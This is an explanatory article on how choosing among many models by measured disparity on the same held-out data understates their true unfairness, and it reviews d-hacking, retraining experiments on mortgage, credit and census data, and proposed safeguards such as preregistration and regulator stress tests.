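# Choosing and judging models on the same held-out data when comparing algorithmic fairness interventions

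## How disparity is measured on held-out data, and why the lowest figure is too low

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science and statistics that studies how automated decisions differ between groups of people, such as women and men, and how to reduce those differences. In much of its practical work, a developer trains several versions of a model used to decide on loans, job applications or medical care, measures how much each version's decisions differ between two groups, and keeps the one with the smallest difference.

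The developer measures each model's disparity on a limited number of people, so every measurement contains some chance error. The model with the lowest measured disparity is usually one whose error made its disparity look smaller than it is. If the developer reports that same measurement as the chosen model's disparity, the reported figure is too low on average. How much too low depends on the number of models, the number of people and how much the models' true disparities differ, and a developer can calculate it with fairly simple mathematics.

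### A lender with a hundred models

Suppose a lender uses a model to approve or refuse loan applications, and its current model approves 35% of applicants from one group and 25% from another. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get the favourable decision. A model's disparity is the difference between the two groups on a chosen rate. Unless another rate is named, disparity here means the gap in selection rates, which is 10 percentage points for this lender. Researchers also measure disparity on other rates, such as the true positive rate, which for a lender would be the approval rate among people who would repay.

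The lender wants a smaller gap without losing accuracy. A fairness intervention is any change to the data, training or decision thresholds that serves this purpose. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) lists the common ones: removing sensitive attributes such as race from the inputs, altering the make-up of the training data, adding a fairness constraint to the training, and adjusting the model's predictions afterwards. This lender uses a simpler intervention, training its model 100 times with different random settings and keeping the least disparate result. According to the same paper, this approach is legally attractive in the United States because the lender uses race only to evaluate finished models and choose among them. Regulators have been warier of methods that use race in training or in setting thresholds.

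Retraining can produce a fairer model because many models can have about the same accuracy but differ in their individual predictions and in their disparity, which is known as model multiplicity. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trace the idea to the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote in 2001 of a "Rashomon effect" in which various models do equally well at the same task. They argue that whenever a model disadvantages a group, there is almost always another that performs equally well and disadvantages the group less, but that developers are unlikely to find it unless they search.

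Disparity can vary widely among models that perform almost equally well overall. In *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications*, Forde, Cooper and colleagues (2021) trained CheXNet, a model that identifies diseases in chest X-rays, 50 times with identical settings. They changed only the random seed, which affected only the order of the training images. Overall performance on any one disease varied by at most 0.0227, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the gap between men and women in true positive rate varied by as much as 22.6 percentage points for a single disease. Some of that range is probably measurement error, because the experiment allowed diseases with little more than 50 test cases per sex, and a gap measured on so few people can easily be 10 points off by chance.

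### The legal interest in a less disparate model

US discrimination law gives companies a further reason to search. A disparate impact claim challenges a practice that applies the same rule to everyone but disadvantages a protected group. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, describe the three steps of such a claim in employment cases. The plaintiff first shows, usually with statistics, that the practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. The employer may then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, a practice that serves the same business need with less disparity. Black and colleagues want to move part of this last burden to the company, which would have to show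 that it searched reasonably for such an alternative before using its model.

Whether a lender faces this test now depends on the kind of loan and the state. Congress wrote the three steps into Title VII, the employment statute, and an agency cannot repeal them, as the National Law Review points out. For credit, however, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau eliminated the corresponding "effects test" from Regulation B, its fair lending rule, effective July 21, 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and Unfair Discrimination Enforcement*, while a proposal to remove the framework from federal housing rules was still pending. Two organisations sued over the credit rule on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. New Jersey, by contrast, adopted rules in December 2025 that apply a test of this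 kind to lending, including the question of a less discriminatory alternative, as JD Supra's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules* explains. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike those rules down, arguing that they push lenders toward race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

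These arguments concern true disparity, the gap a model would produce among applicants in general. A lender searching for a better model can compare only measured disparities, and it needs the right data to measure them.

### Training, validation and test sets

The lender fits its models to the records of some of its past applicants, called the training set. It cannot use the same records to rank the models afterwards. Training adjusts a model until its predictions match the training records, including patterns that are there by chance, and a flexible model matches those chance patterns more closely than a simple one does. At the extreme, a model could store the outcome of every applicant in the training set in a table. It would make no errors on the training set, but it could not predict the outcome for a new applicant.

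Disparity on the training set is unreliable for the same reason. If the lender adds a penalty for unequal approval rates, a flexible model can reduce the penalty through small adjustments around particular people in the training records, which may not make approval rates any more equal among new applicants. Some candidate models will depend more on such adjustments than others, so their ranking by disparity on the training set may differ from their ranking on new applicants.

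The lender therefore keeps some records, called held-out data, out of training. A validation set (some papers call it an evaluation set) is held-out data used to choose among candidate models. A test set is held-out data used only after the choice is final, to estimate how the chosen model performs. The same records could serve as either, depending on when the lender uses them. If the lender checks its choice on the test set, dislikes the result and picks another candidate, the test set has become a second validation set.

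Held-out data remove the error caused by a model memorising chance patterns in its training data. If the lender chooses a model before measuring its gap on held-out people, the measured gap is correct on average, though any single measurement may be too high or too low by chance.

### The error in one measurement

Suppose the held-out people are a random sample of the lender's applicants. Another sample would have contained other people and given a slightly different gap. The standard error describes how large such chance differences typically are. A selection rate *p* measured on *n* people has a sampling variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and for two separate groups the variances add:

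standard error of the gap = √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ]

With approval rates of 35% and 25% and 1,000 people in each group, the standard error of the gap is √(0.0002275 + 0.0001875) ≈ 0.0204, or about 2 percentage points. In about 95 samples out of 100, the measured gap lies within two standard errors of the true one, so a model with a true gap of 10 points will usually have a measured gap between 6 and 14 points.

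The standard error depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. If the lender has 1,000 people from the first group but only 200 from the second, the standard error rises to 3.4 points, and adding people to the first group barely lowers it. Raghavan and Kim make a related point with two imaginary firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, a gap of 10 points. One firm has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10 of each. The formula gives a standard error of about 6 points for the larger firm and 19 for the smaller. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the gap would have favoured women.

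For a lender with thousands of records, an error of 2 points on a gap of 10 points is tolerable if the lender measures only one model. It becomes a problem when the lender takes the minimum of many such measurements.

### The lowest of a hundred measurements

Each measured gap is the sum of the model's true gap and an error:

measured gap = true gap + error

Suppose two candidate models both have a true gap of 10 points, and each model's measured gap is equally likely to be 8 or 12, independently of the other's. The lowest figure is 12 only if both measure as 12, which happens a quarter of the time, and 8 otherwise. It therefore averages 9, so choosing the minimum understates the true gap by one point on average, even though neither measurement is biased.

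The lender has 100 candidates. Assume for now that every one of them has a true gap of exactly 10 points, so that the search can achieve nothing, and that the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, and by symmetry the smallest averages −2.51. The lowest measured gap therefore averages

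10 − 2.51 × 2 ≈ 5 points.

On paper the lender has halved its disparity. In fact it has exchanged one model for another with the same disparity.

This difference of 5 points is the selection effect, the average difference between the chosen model's true and measured disparity that arises because the lender chose the model for its measurement. Statisticians and economists also know it as the winner's curse, after the bidder who wins an auction by overestimating what the item is worth. It grows with the number of candidates, but more and more slowly:

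| Candidates | Average size of the most extreme standard normal error | Average lowest measured gap (true gap 10, standard error 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 7.9 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.5 |

The reported gap drops fastest over the first few candidates. Four already take off 2 points, while going from 100 to 1,000 takes off only another 1.5. De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) prove in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* that, for a broad class of error distributions, the effect is at most proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of models, divided by the square root of the number of observations. A lender with four times as many held-out people has half the standard error and, in the example, half the selection effect, so its lowest gap would average 7.5 instead of 5.

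Machine learning researchers knew about this effect long before anyone applied it to fairness. In 2010, Gavin Cawley and Nicola Talbot showed that random variation in the score used to choose among models is enough to cause overfitting during selection, which makes performance estimates too optimistic. Animal breeders knew the underlying arithmetic much earlier, because the offspring of the best animals in a herd are, on average, less exceptional than their parents.

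### Candidates measured on the same people

The assumption of independent errors is unrealistic for a lender. The lender scores all 100 candidate models on the same held-out applicants, so the errors are positively correlated. If the sample happens to contain unusually strong applicants from the second group, nearly every model will show a smaller gap than it should.

Each candidate's error can be split into a part that all candidates share and a part that is individual to that candidate. The shared part moves every measurement up or down together, so only the individual part affects which candidate comes out lowest. If the correlation between any two candidates' errors is 0.75, three quarters of the error variance is shared and one quarter is individual. The standard deviation of the individual part is then 2 × √0.25, or 1 point, and the lowest measured gap averages 10 − 2.51 × 1, or about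 7.5 points. The selection effect is half what it would be if the errors were independent.

A correlation of 0.75 is easy to reach. For two models with the lender's approval rates, it means that their decisions differ for about 11% of applicants in the first group and 9% in the second. Models trained the same way except for the random seed may well differ on fewer applicants.

The shared part of the error still affects the reported figure. It adds no bias, because it averages zero over many possible samples, but the lender has only one sample. In this example the shared error has a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so all 100 measurements could easily be 2 points too high or too low together. The lender could not detect this by comparing the candidates with one another.

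### When some candidates really are fairer

Model multiplicity implies that the candidates' true gaps differ, although we have so far assumed they are the same. Suppose the true gaps follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 1 point, and the errors are again independent with a standard deviation of 2 points.

The measured gaps now vary because of both real differences and error. Their variances add, so the measured gaps have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24 points. The lowest of 100 measured gaps is on average 10 − 2.51 × 2.24, or about 4.4 points.

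Real differences between candidates account for only 1 of the total variance of 5, or one fifth. With normal distributions, that fraction is also the slope of the line that predicts the true gap from the measured one, so a candidate that measures 5 points below the average is truly 1 point below it on average. The same rule applies to the winner because the lender chose it using only the measurements. The winner measures 5.6 points below the average, so its true gap is about 1.1 points below it, or about 8.9.

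The lender reports a cut of 5.6 points but has achieved a cut of 1.1, so it overstates the improvement. The search still helped, because it reduced the gap from 10 points to 8.9. On average, selecting by measured disparity does at least as well as picking a candidate at random.

That error can make a model appear to meet a threshold that it actually fails. The four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb in US employment practice, treats a selection rate below 80% of the other group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. Raghavan and Kim stress that it is not a legal rule and that courts have generally declined to treat it as decisive, but developers often use it as a target. If the lender's approval rate for the first group stays at 35%, the winner's measured gap of 4.4 points gives a ratio of 87%, which is above the threshold. Its true gap of 8.9 points gives a ratio of 75%, which is below it.

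The general formula needs four quantities. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the true gaps, *e* the standard deviation of the individual errors, *K* the number of candidates, and *κ* the average maximum of *K* standard normal draws (2.51 for 100). The share of variance that is real is

*h* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

and then, on average,

apparent improvement = *κ* √(*s*² + *e*²)

real improvement = *h* × apparent improvement

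selection effect = (1 − *h*) × apparent improvement

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive this result for candidates that share part of their error, and show that the shared part drops out of the average as long as the people or test items are new. In the lender's case, *h* is 0.2 and the selection effect is 4.5 points, a little less than the 5 points for equal candidates. De la Pena and colleagues prove that true differences between models can only reduce the effect, because the winner's error cannot be more favourable than the most favourable error among the candidates.

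*h* does not depend on the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates instead of 100, the apparent improvement rises from 5.6 to 7.2 points and the real one from 1.1 to 1.4, so the lender still overstates the improvement fivefold. If the individual error *e* falls from 2 points to 1, because the lender has four times as many held-out people or because the candidates' errors have a correlation of 0.75, *h* rises to one half. With 100 candidates, the apparent improvement then shrinks from 5.6 to 3.5 points, while the real one grows from 1.1 to 1.8.

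Hu and Tang also checked the formula against data, though in a different field. Their candidates were instructions that language models had rewritten for themselves, and the score was accuracy on a task. They took 600 questions that had not been used to produce the instructions and split them into two parts. They picked the best candidate on one part and used the other to measure how much of its lead was real. They repeated this over 200 random splits in each of nine settings, using between 8 and 256 questions to pick the winner. The share of the lead that the formula predicted would be real differed from the observed share by 0.064 on average. When they used 16 questions to pick the winner, between 1% and 51% of its apparent lead was real, depending on the setting.

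Their result also points to a limit of the normal assumption. A few of the rewritten instructions performed very badly, which made the formula overstate the real share. Such candidates widen the spread of true performance, which raises *h*, but they are never selected, so the spread among the candidates that might be selected is narrower than *h* implies. A lender would have the same problem if its training procedure occasionally produced a model with extreme disparity.

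### An opposite error when the gap is close to zero

Chance error can also make a disparity look too large. Developers often report the absolute gap, which ignores which group has the higher rate. If two groups have equal true approval rates, the measured difference will be slightly above zero in some samples and slightly below in others, but the absolute value makes all of these differences positive. With a standard error of 2 points, a model with no disparity shows an absolute gap of 1.6 points on average. At a true gap of 10 points the effect is negligible, because the measured difference almost never changes sign.

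Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved this upward bias for several common summaries of group differences. One of them, the average distance of the groups' rates from their mean, is half the absolute gap when there are two groups. The bias becomes severe when there are many small groups. In one simulation, 100 groups of 50 people all had the same true rate. They computed a 95% interval for the variation between groups, and it never contained the true value in 1,000 repetitions. To correct the bias, they measure variation by the variance and subtract the part due to sampling error. For two groups, this amounts to squaring the measured gap and subtracting the squared standard error. When they applied a refined version of the correction to an income model built on US census records, apparent differences in true positive rate between racial groups and between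 age groups were no longer distinguishable from zero.

Both errors occur in a search among nearly fair models. Suppose the true gaps of the lender's 100 candidates are scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, some favouring one group and some the other, and the measurements have independent errors of 2 points as before. A candidate picked at random has an average true absolute gap of 0.8 points and an average measured one of 1.8, so the measured gap is too high on average. The candidate with the lowest measured absolute gap will show almost exactly zero, because among so many candidates one is nearly certain to measure close to zero by luck. Its true absolute gap averages 0.7 points, so the measured gap is too low, and the search has hardly improved on a random pick. Correcting for the upward bias would lower the measured gap further and make the understatement worse.

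### Changes in the people and changes in the models

The selection effect arises even if future applicants resemble the held-out ones in every respect. Data shift is a separate problem, in which the lender uses a model on a different population from the one it measured the model on. If the lender measures its candidate models on last year's applicants and then opens branches in another region, the chosen model's gap may widen or narrow because different people are applying. A test set of last year's applicants would reveal the selection effect but not the data shift.

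Data shift is easy to confuse with a change in the models. A training procedure with random elements can produce many different models from the same data, and the probability distribution over those models is the procedure's model distribution. The 50 X-ray models of Forde and colleagues were draws from one such distribution. If the lender adds a fairness penalty, or replaces decision trees with a neural network, it draws from a new model distribution even though the applicants are the same. In the lender's example, the mean of 10 points, the standard deviation of 1 point and the resulting real share of one fifth all describe a single model distribution. A pool of candidates from different training methods may need separate figures for each method.

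## Ten random splits of mortgage and credit data

Black, Gillis and Hall were the first to state this problem for US discrimination law, in *D-Hacking* (2024). They worried that a company could search through many models, pick one with a low disparity on a particular sample, and present that figure as evidence that it complies with the law. They called this discrimination-hacking, or d-hacking, and stressed that a company can do it by accident as well as on purpose.

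The name "d-hacking" comes from p-hacking, a problem in the social sciences. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value, the probability of getting a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect, is below 5%. A researcher who runs 20 independent tests where no real effect exists still has a 64% chance of at least one significant result. If the researcher publishes only that one, readers cannot tell that it arose by chance. In d-hacking, a developer tries out models instead of analyses, looking for a low disparity instead of a low p-value.

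Gillis had already used the term in a 2022 project description for Columbia University's Data Science Institute. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) drew the same analogy for a different abuse, in which a developer keeps the model fixed and tries various fairness metrics or protected attributes until one gives a favourable result.

Courts have long required plaintiffs to show that a disparity is statistically significant, which screens out claims based on chance differences in a small sample. Black and colleagues argue that a company claiming its model is fair should face comparable scrutiny. They reviewed US policy documents from 2022 and 2023, including an executive order on AI that President Trump has since revoked, and found that the documents called for robust evidence of safety and performance but included little about whether fairness measurements were reliable.

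### Four model types, ten splits

To show that the danger arises in practice, they trained four common types of model: decision trees, logistic regression, random forests and support vector machines (SVMs). They used Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for reducing disparity, to push each model towards equal selection rates for men and women. One data set held 2,754 mortgage applications from the Boston area, and the other was German Credit, a standard benchmark with 1,000 borrowers classed as good or bad risks.

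Ten times, they split each data set at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, trained all four model types, and measured each model's gap on the test part. For each data set, they then took the model type with the highest average gap and found the split on which it did best. That type was logistic regression for both data sets. The table gives the gap between men and women in percentage points.

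| Model type | Mortgages, average of ten splits | Mortgages, best split for logistic regression | German Credit, average of ten splits | German Credit, best split for logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.61 | 12.79 | 8.92 | 6.27 |
| Logistic regression | 20.08 | 6.74 | 9.22 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 9.47 | 10.92 | 8.59 | 3.59 |
| SVM | 9.01 | 8.40 | 8.13 | 5.01 |

On the mortgage data, logistic regression has about twice the average gap of the other three model types, yet on one split it looks like the fairest of the four. Its accuracy on that split was 92.6%, slightly above its average, so the accuracy would have given a developer no warning. On German Credit its gap falls from 9.22 points to 0.80.

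Neural networks behaved the same way. Of four network designs tested on the mortgage data, the one with the highest average gap, 10.78 points, had a gap of only 0.69 points on its best split. Black and colleagues also tried a training method that is meant to be fair to groups defined by combinations of attributes, such as women of a particular race. Over five splits of German Credit, logistic regression again had the highest average gap, 9.85 points, but its gap on the first split was below 1 point.

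### Why the figures move so much

Each random split determines whose data is used to train the model and whose is used to test it, so ten splits produce ten different models, each tested on a different group of people. Some of the spread in the results comes from real differences between the models, and some is measurement error. The experiment does not separate the two, but the sizes of the test sets give a rough idea of how large the error must be.

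A German Credit test set has 200 people, about 62 of whom are labeled as women. If the model classes about three quarters of each group as good risks, the standard error of the gap is 6.6 points. If a single model with a true gap of 8 points were tested on ten such samples, its measured absolute gap would average 8.7 points, close to the averages in the table, and there would be roughly a one in three chance that at least one measurement was 0.8 points or lower. Measurement error could therefore explain the most striking figure in the experiment even if retraining changed nothing.

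Chance could also explain why logistic regression ranked as the least fair model type on German Credit. The four averages lie within 1.1 points of each other, and each has a standard error of nearly 2 points.

German Credit also does not reliably record who is a woman. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, list it among the popular benchmarks with known flaws, which include severe coding mistakes. They cite the statistician Ulrike Grömping, whose corrected code table puts single men in the same category as women who are not single. The instability is still real, but the measured gap may not be a gap between men and women.

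The mortgage result is harder to explain by measurement error. If a fifth of the 551 people in each test set were women, and all ten models truly approved 75% of women and 95% of men, the standard error of each measured gap would be about 4.3 points. The lowest of the ten measured gaps would then average 13 or 14 points. Logistic regression's lowest was 6.74 points, so the models' true gaps probably differed.

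*Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes a later test that retrained a small neural network with a new random seed but kept the test set the same. The two networks' decisions differed on 3.6% of a mortgage test set, and on between 3.4% and 8.0% of three other test sets. Because both networks were tested on the same people, these differences came from the model rather than the test data. They changed 6 of 60 fairness verdicts, all of them about statistical significance or about whether two groups' rates were close enough to count as equivalent.

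### Picking a split and picking a model

Reporting the lowest figure from ten splits is usually more misleading than reporting the lowest from ten models compared on one split. Each split has a new test set, and two random test sets of this kind share only about a fifth of their people, so their errors are close to independent, unlike those of models compared on a single split.

Reporting only the best of ten splits is hard to justify honestly. Comparing models on one split and keeping the fairest is ordinary practice, and a careful developer can do it without realising that the chosen model's figure is too low. Gillis's 2022 project description included a plan to study this second case by searching a large family of models for the fairest and then testing it on held-out data. The published experiment mainly shows how much the figures can vary between splits.

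It also doesn't show how often an honest developer would choose the wrong type. Someone who compares the four types on a single random split will be misled only if that split happens to favour the wrong one. Black and colleagues published one such split per data set, chosen because logistic regression did best on it, and did not report how many of the ten splits would have led to the same mistake.

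### Earlier and later tests of fairness interventions

Four years earlier, Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020) had examined the same instability with many more splits in *Debiasing classifiers*. They applied three fairness interventions to random forests on nine data sets. One gave different weights to the training records, and the other two changed some of the model's predictions afterwards. For each combination they used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the other nine. They repeated this ten times with new divisions, for 100 splits, and compared the model's fairness with and without the intervention on every split.

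None of the three interventions worked consistently. In nearly all the experiments, the intervention made the model fairer on some splits and less fair on others. The uncertainty in the fairness measure was usually about ten times the uncertainty in accuracy, so a number of splits that is ample for comparing accuracy can be far too small for comparing disparity.

Agrawal and colleagues traced part of this to rare groups. The fairness part of their formula for the variance of a model's measured performance has a term for each group, divided by that group's share of the population. If a group's share falls from 50% to 5%, its term becomes ten times as large. They confirmed the pattern in simulations with 20,000 records. They also found that in 12 of the 27 combinations of data set and intervention, applying only part of the correction produced a fairer model on new data than applying all of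 it.

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found a related problem in neural networks trained on COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants. Disparity was higher on test data than on training data, especially when training data was scarce. Some fairness interventions doubled the gap between test and training disparity compared with ordinary training. The paper's mathematical bound on this gap also grows as the groups become more unequal in size.

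Simson and colleagues then repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, running seven interventions and an ordinary logistic regression on 136 combinations of data set and protected attribute. They used five splits for each combination, which produced 5,440 models in total. The ranking of the interventions changed from one data set to the next, and no method was consistently best. Many interventions changed the disparity by no more than one percentage point.

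*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Narla tested one intervention, which sets a separate decision threshold for each group, on data from seven sources. It reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 models that started with a gap above 20 points and increased it in the other 5. Four of the five increases came from groups with very few people. Narla measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates, however small those groups were, and the COMPAS test set, for example, contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the intervention reduced the gap in 13 of the 14 cases.

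The remaining failure was a random forest that predicted students' results. It had fitted its training records perfectly, and the thresholds had been chosen on those same records. The original thresholds had raised its gap from 23.5 points to 36.3, while thresholds chosen on held-out data reduced it to 0.7. This is good evidence that some apparent failures of fairness interventions come from measurement or set-up. It does not overturn the 2020 findings, because Agrawal and colleagues compared only two groups at a time and tested other interventions. For the logistic regression and boosted-tree models that Narla checked, held-out thresholds reduced the gap by less than the original ones did.

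### Moving the model to another place

In their second experiment, Black and colleagues looked at data shift. They trained and tested the four model types on mortgage applications from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and then applied the same models to applications from more rural parts of the region. They did the same with census data, training models to predict income in California and applying them in Tennessee. The table again shows the gap between men and women in percentage points.

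| Model type | Suffolk County | Outlying Boston area | California | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.81 | 12.07 | 7.83 | 10.22 |
| Logistic regression | 8.69 | 30.63 | 3.52 | 9.66 |
| Random forest | 1.02 | 5.94 | 8.81 | 12.74 |
| SVM | 1.12 | 2.68 | 3.26 | 11.48 |

The random forest looks fairest in Suffolk County, but the SVM looks fairest in the outlying area. The SVM has the smallest gap in California but ranks third in Tennessee, behind logistic regression and the decision tree.

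The change of winner in the mortgage data is weak evidence because the two models were effectively tied before the move. The reported accuracies are consistent with a Suffolk test set of only 127 people. In a sample of that size, changing the decision on one applicant moves the gap by at least 0.8 points, and the random forest led by only 0.1.

The census results are clearer because the California test set had almost 10,000 people. In California, the SVM's gap was 5.6 points smaller than the random forest's, a difference well beyond chance. In Tennessee, the difference was only 1.3 points, and all four models had larger gaps than in California. A developer who chose the SVM for its 3.3-point gap in California would have had a gap of about 11.5 points in Tennessee.

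A clean test set would not have prevented this. The difference between the gap a developer measures and the gap among new applicants has two parts:

gap in new population − measured gap = (gap in new population − gap in old population) + (gap in old population − measured gap)

The selection effect falls in the second part. A fresh test set of Californians would make that part zero on average but leave the first part unchanged. Even with the records of every Californian, the developer would have learned only that the SVM has a small gap in California.

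Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026), in *FairSelect*, tested models under a large shift of this kind. They developed models to predict strokes in patients with an irregular heartbeat, using data on 8,777 patients from six US states, and tested them on 2,383 patients from five other states in later years. Black patients made up 9% of the first group and 28% of the second, and strokes were twice as common in the second. When they applied a single fairness intervention, the gap in selection rates fell in only 27.4% of runs, and the gap in error rates in 22.3%. They did not report the same comparison on new patients from the original states, so it is unclear how many of these failures the shift caused.

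The way a developer builds the test set can also create a shift. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) tests language models that predict income from census records. Replacing an artificially balanced test set with a random sample of 512 people increased the measured gap in selection rates by 138.4% on average. Earlier studies that reported good results had often used balanced test sets.

### What the proposed remedies would fix

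Black and colleagues proposed several safeguards, each addressing a different source of error. The simplest is to treat disparity as carefully as accuracy, by averaging it over several splits and reporting a confidence interval. Averaging would have exposed the problem with logistic regression on the mortgage data. A confidence interval would have helped on German Credit, where the standard error was 6.6 points, so a measured gap of 0.8 points is compatible with a true gap of more than 13.

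All the splits reuse the same people, so averaging would still leave an error of about 3 points for German Credit, however many splits the developer drew. The average also describes what a training procedure typically produces, which may differ from the one model a lender uses. And if the lender compares many procedures and reports the lowest average, there is still a selection effect, though a smaller one.

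Another proposal is that companies register their fairness testing procedure before they see any results. This would stop a company from choosing a convenient split or metric afterwards. It would not remove the selection effect by itself, because a company could register and follow a plan to train 100 models and report the lowest measured gap. The plan would also have to specify how the company will estimate the chosen model's disparity without reusing the data it used to choose that model.

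Advance registration is still unusual in this field. For *Qistas*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) published their hypotheses, metrics and rules for excluding data before testing the fairness of language models in Iraq. They knew of no earlier fairness benchmark for language models that had done this. They also calculated in advance the smallest difference their test could detect.

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, designed an audit for insurers and lenders in which the auditor fixes every design choice beforehand. The result can be pass, fail or insufficient information. A company passes only if the data rule out a disparity larger than an agreed tolerance, so it cannot pass just because the sample is too small to reveal a problem. If the tolerance were 5 points, the gap of 0.8 on German Credit would count as insufficient information.

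Black and colleagues also want companies to document every analysis they ran before choosing a model. This record does not correct the reported figure, but regulators can use it to see how many candidates the company compared. Without that number, nobody outside the company can judge how large the selection effect might be.

Data shift needs a different remedy. For models that a vendor sells to many users, Black and colleagues propose a simple tool that lets each user test the model on its own population. A bank in Tennessee could discover that a model from California has a much larger gap among its own applicants. The bank would need only the model's decisions and the applicants' groups to measure selection rates, but it would also need to know who repaid to measure true positive rates. A small bank may have too few applicants to measure either rate precisely.

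Black and colleagues' last proposal is for the regulator to run a stress test on hypothetical applicants that the company has not seen. The company could not have chosen its model to suit these data, so the first result would be free of the selection effect. Repeated submissions would turn the hidden data into another validation set, so they suggest that the regulator replace the data regularly or use several sets.

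## Ten thousand retrained models on census and credit data

The mortgage experiment showed how much a disparity figure can change from one random split to the next. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) tested the more usual kind of search, in which a developer compares many models on a single split. They asked whether keeping the least disparate of up to 100 retrained models reduces disparity among people whose data was not used to choose the model, and how often the chosen model is the best of the 100.

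### How the search worked

The experiments used two public data sets. Adult holds 32,561 records from the 1994 US census, and the models use marital status, weekly working hours, education and type of employment to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. German Credit is the same set of 1,000 borrowers as before, with the same unreliable coding of sex. The models use five features, including credit history and loan size, to classify these borrowers as good or bad risks. In both data sets the two groups are men and women, and sex is not an input to any of the models.

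They also measured each model's utility, which stands for the firm's interest in accurate decisions:

utility = true positive rate − λ × false positive rate

For a lender, the false positive rate is the share of bad borrowers it approves, and the true positive rate is the share of good borrowers it approves. The weight λ sets how heavily the first rate counts against the second. If λ is 1, a model that approves 70% of good borrowers and 30% of bad ones has a utility of 0.4, and a perfect model has a utility of 1. Laufer and colleagues do not give the λ behind their results, so the changes in utility are hard to translate into losses or profits.

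They split each data set into training, validation and test sets, and trained 10,000 models for each search. In one kind of search, they trained each model on a new sample as large as the training set, drawn from it at random with replacement. They did this with decision trees, logistic regression and random forests. In the other kind, they changed only the random seed between models. They ran this search only with random forests, which depend heavily on random numbers. They then recorded every model's disparity and utility on all three sets.

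To imitate a firm's search, they sampled up to 100 of the 10,000 models at random and kept the one with the lowest disparity on the validation set. They then compared that model's test-set results with the average for all the models in the sample. They repeated this 2,000 times for each number of models sampled.

The comparison with the average candidate estimates the real improvement in the earlier formula, which is how much the choice beats a random pick. The same comparison on the validation set would give the apparent improvement, and the difference between the two would be the selection effect. Laufer and colleagues recorded the figures needed for the validation comparison but did not report it, so their results show how much a search helps but not how much a firm would overstate the benefit.

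### A lower gap on Adult, no clear change on German Credit

The table gives the results for searches through 100 candidates. Changes in disparity are in percentage points, and a minus sign means the chosen model had less disparity than the average candidate. An asterisk marks a change that went in the same direction in at least 95% of the 2,000 draws.

| Data set | Model | Search | Change in disparity | Change in utility | Chosen model also least disparate on the test set |
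|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Decision tree | Resampling | −4.53* | −0.0110 | 73.10% |
| Adult | Logistic regression | Resampling | −1.70* | −0.0189* | 63.90% |
| Adult | Random forest | New seed | −0.58* | +0.0130* | 29.80% |
| Adult | Random forest | Resampling | −0.96* | +0.0119* | 37.40% |
| German Credit | Decision tree | Resampling | −0.19 | −0.0008 | 1.05% |
| German Credit | Logistic regression | Resampling | −1.36 | −0.0061 | 1.75% |
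| German Credit | Random forest | New seed | +0.15 | −0.0032 | 0.40% |
| German Credit | Random forest | Resampling | −0.61 | +0.0034 | 1.25% |

Every search on Adult reduced disparity. The random forests also gained utility, but logistic regression lost utility, so a firm could argue that the chosen logistic regression model no longer met its business needs. The search doesn't prevent losses in utility because it ranks candidates by disparity alone.

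On German Credit, none of the reductions was significant by this standard, and searching through new seeds made the gap slightly larger on average. Laufer and colleagues attribute this to the much smaller sample and the tiny starting disparity.

### How often the search finds the best candidate

A firm that picked one of 100 candidates at random would find the least disparate one 1% of the time, or about 20 times in 2,000 draws. The four German Credit searches found it between 8 and 35 times, so the validation set was almost useless for predicting which model would have the smallest gap on the test set. Eight is fewer than random choice would normally produce, probably because every draw used the same validation and test people, and the forests' rankings on the two sets happened to be slightly negatively correlated.

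On Adult, the searches found the least disparate model in 30% to 73% of draws. Rates that high require the validation and test sets to rank the candidates almost identically. If the two sets are equally large, the correlation between a candidate's two measured gaps equals *h*, the share of the variation in measured gaps that is real. Under the lender example's normality assumptions, where *h* was 0.2, a search through 100 candidates would pick the one with the lowest test-set gap about 3% of the time. A rate of 30% requires an *h* of roughly 0.8, and 73% requires about 0.98.

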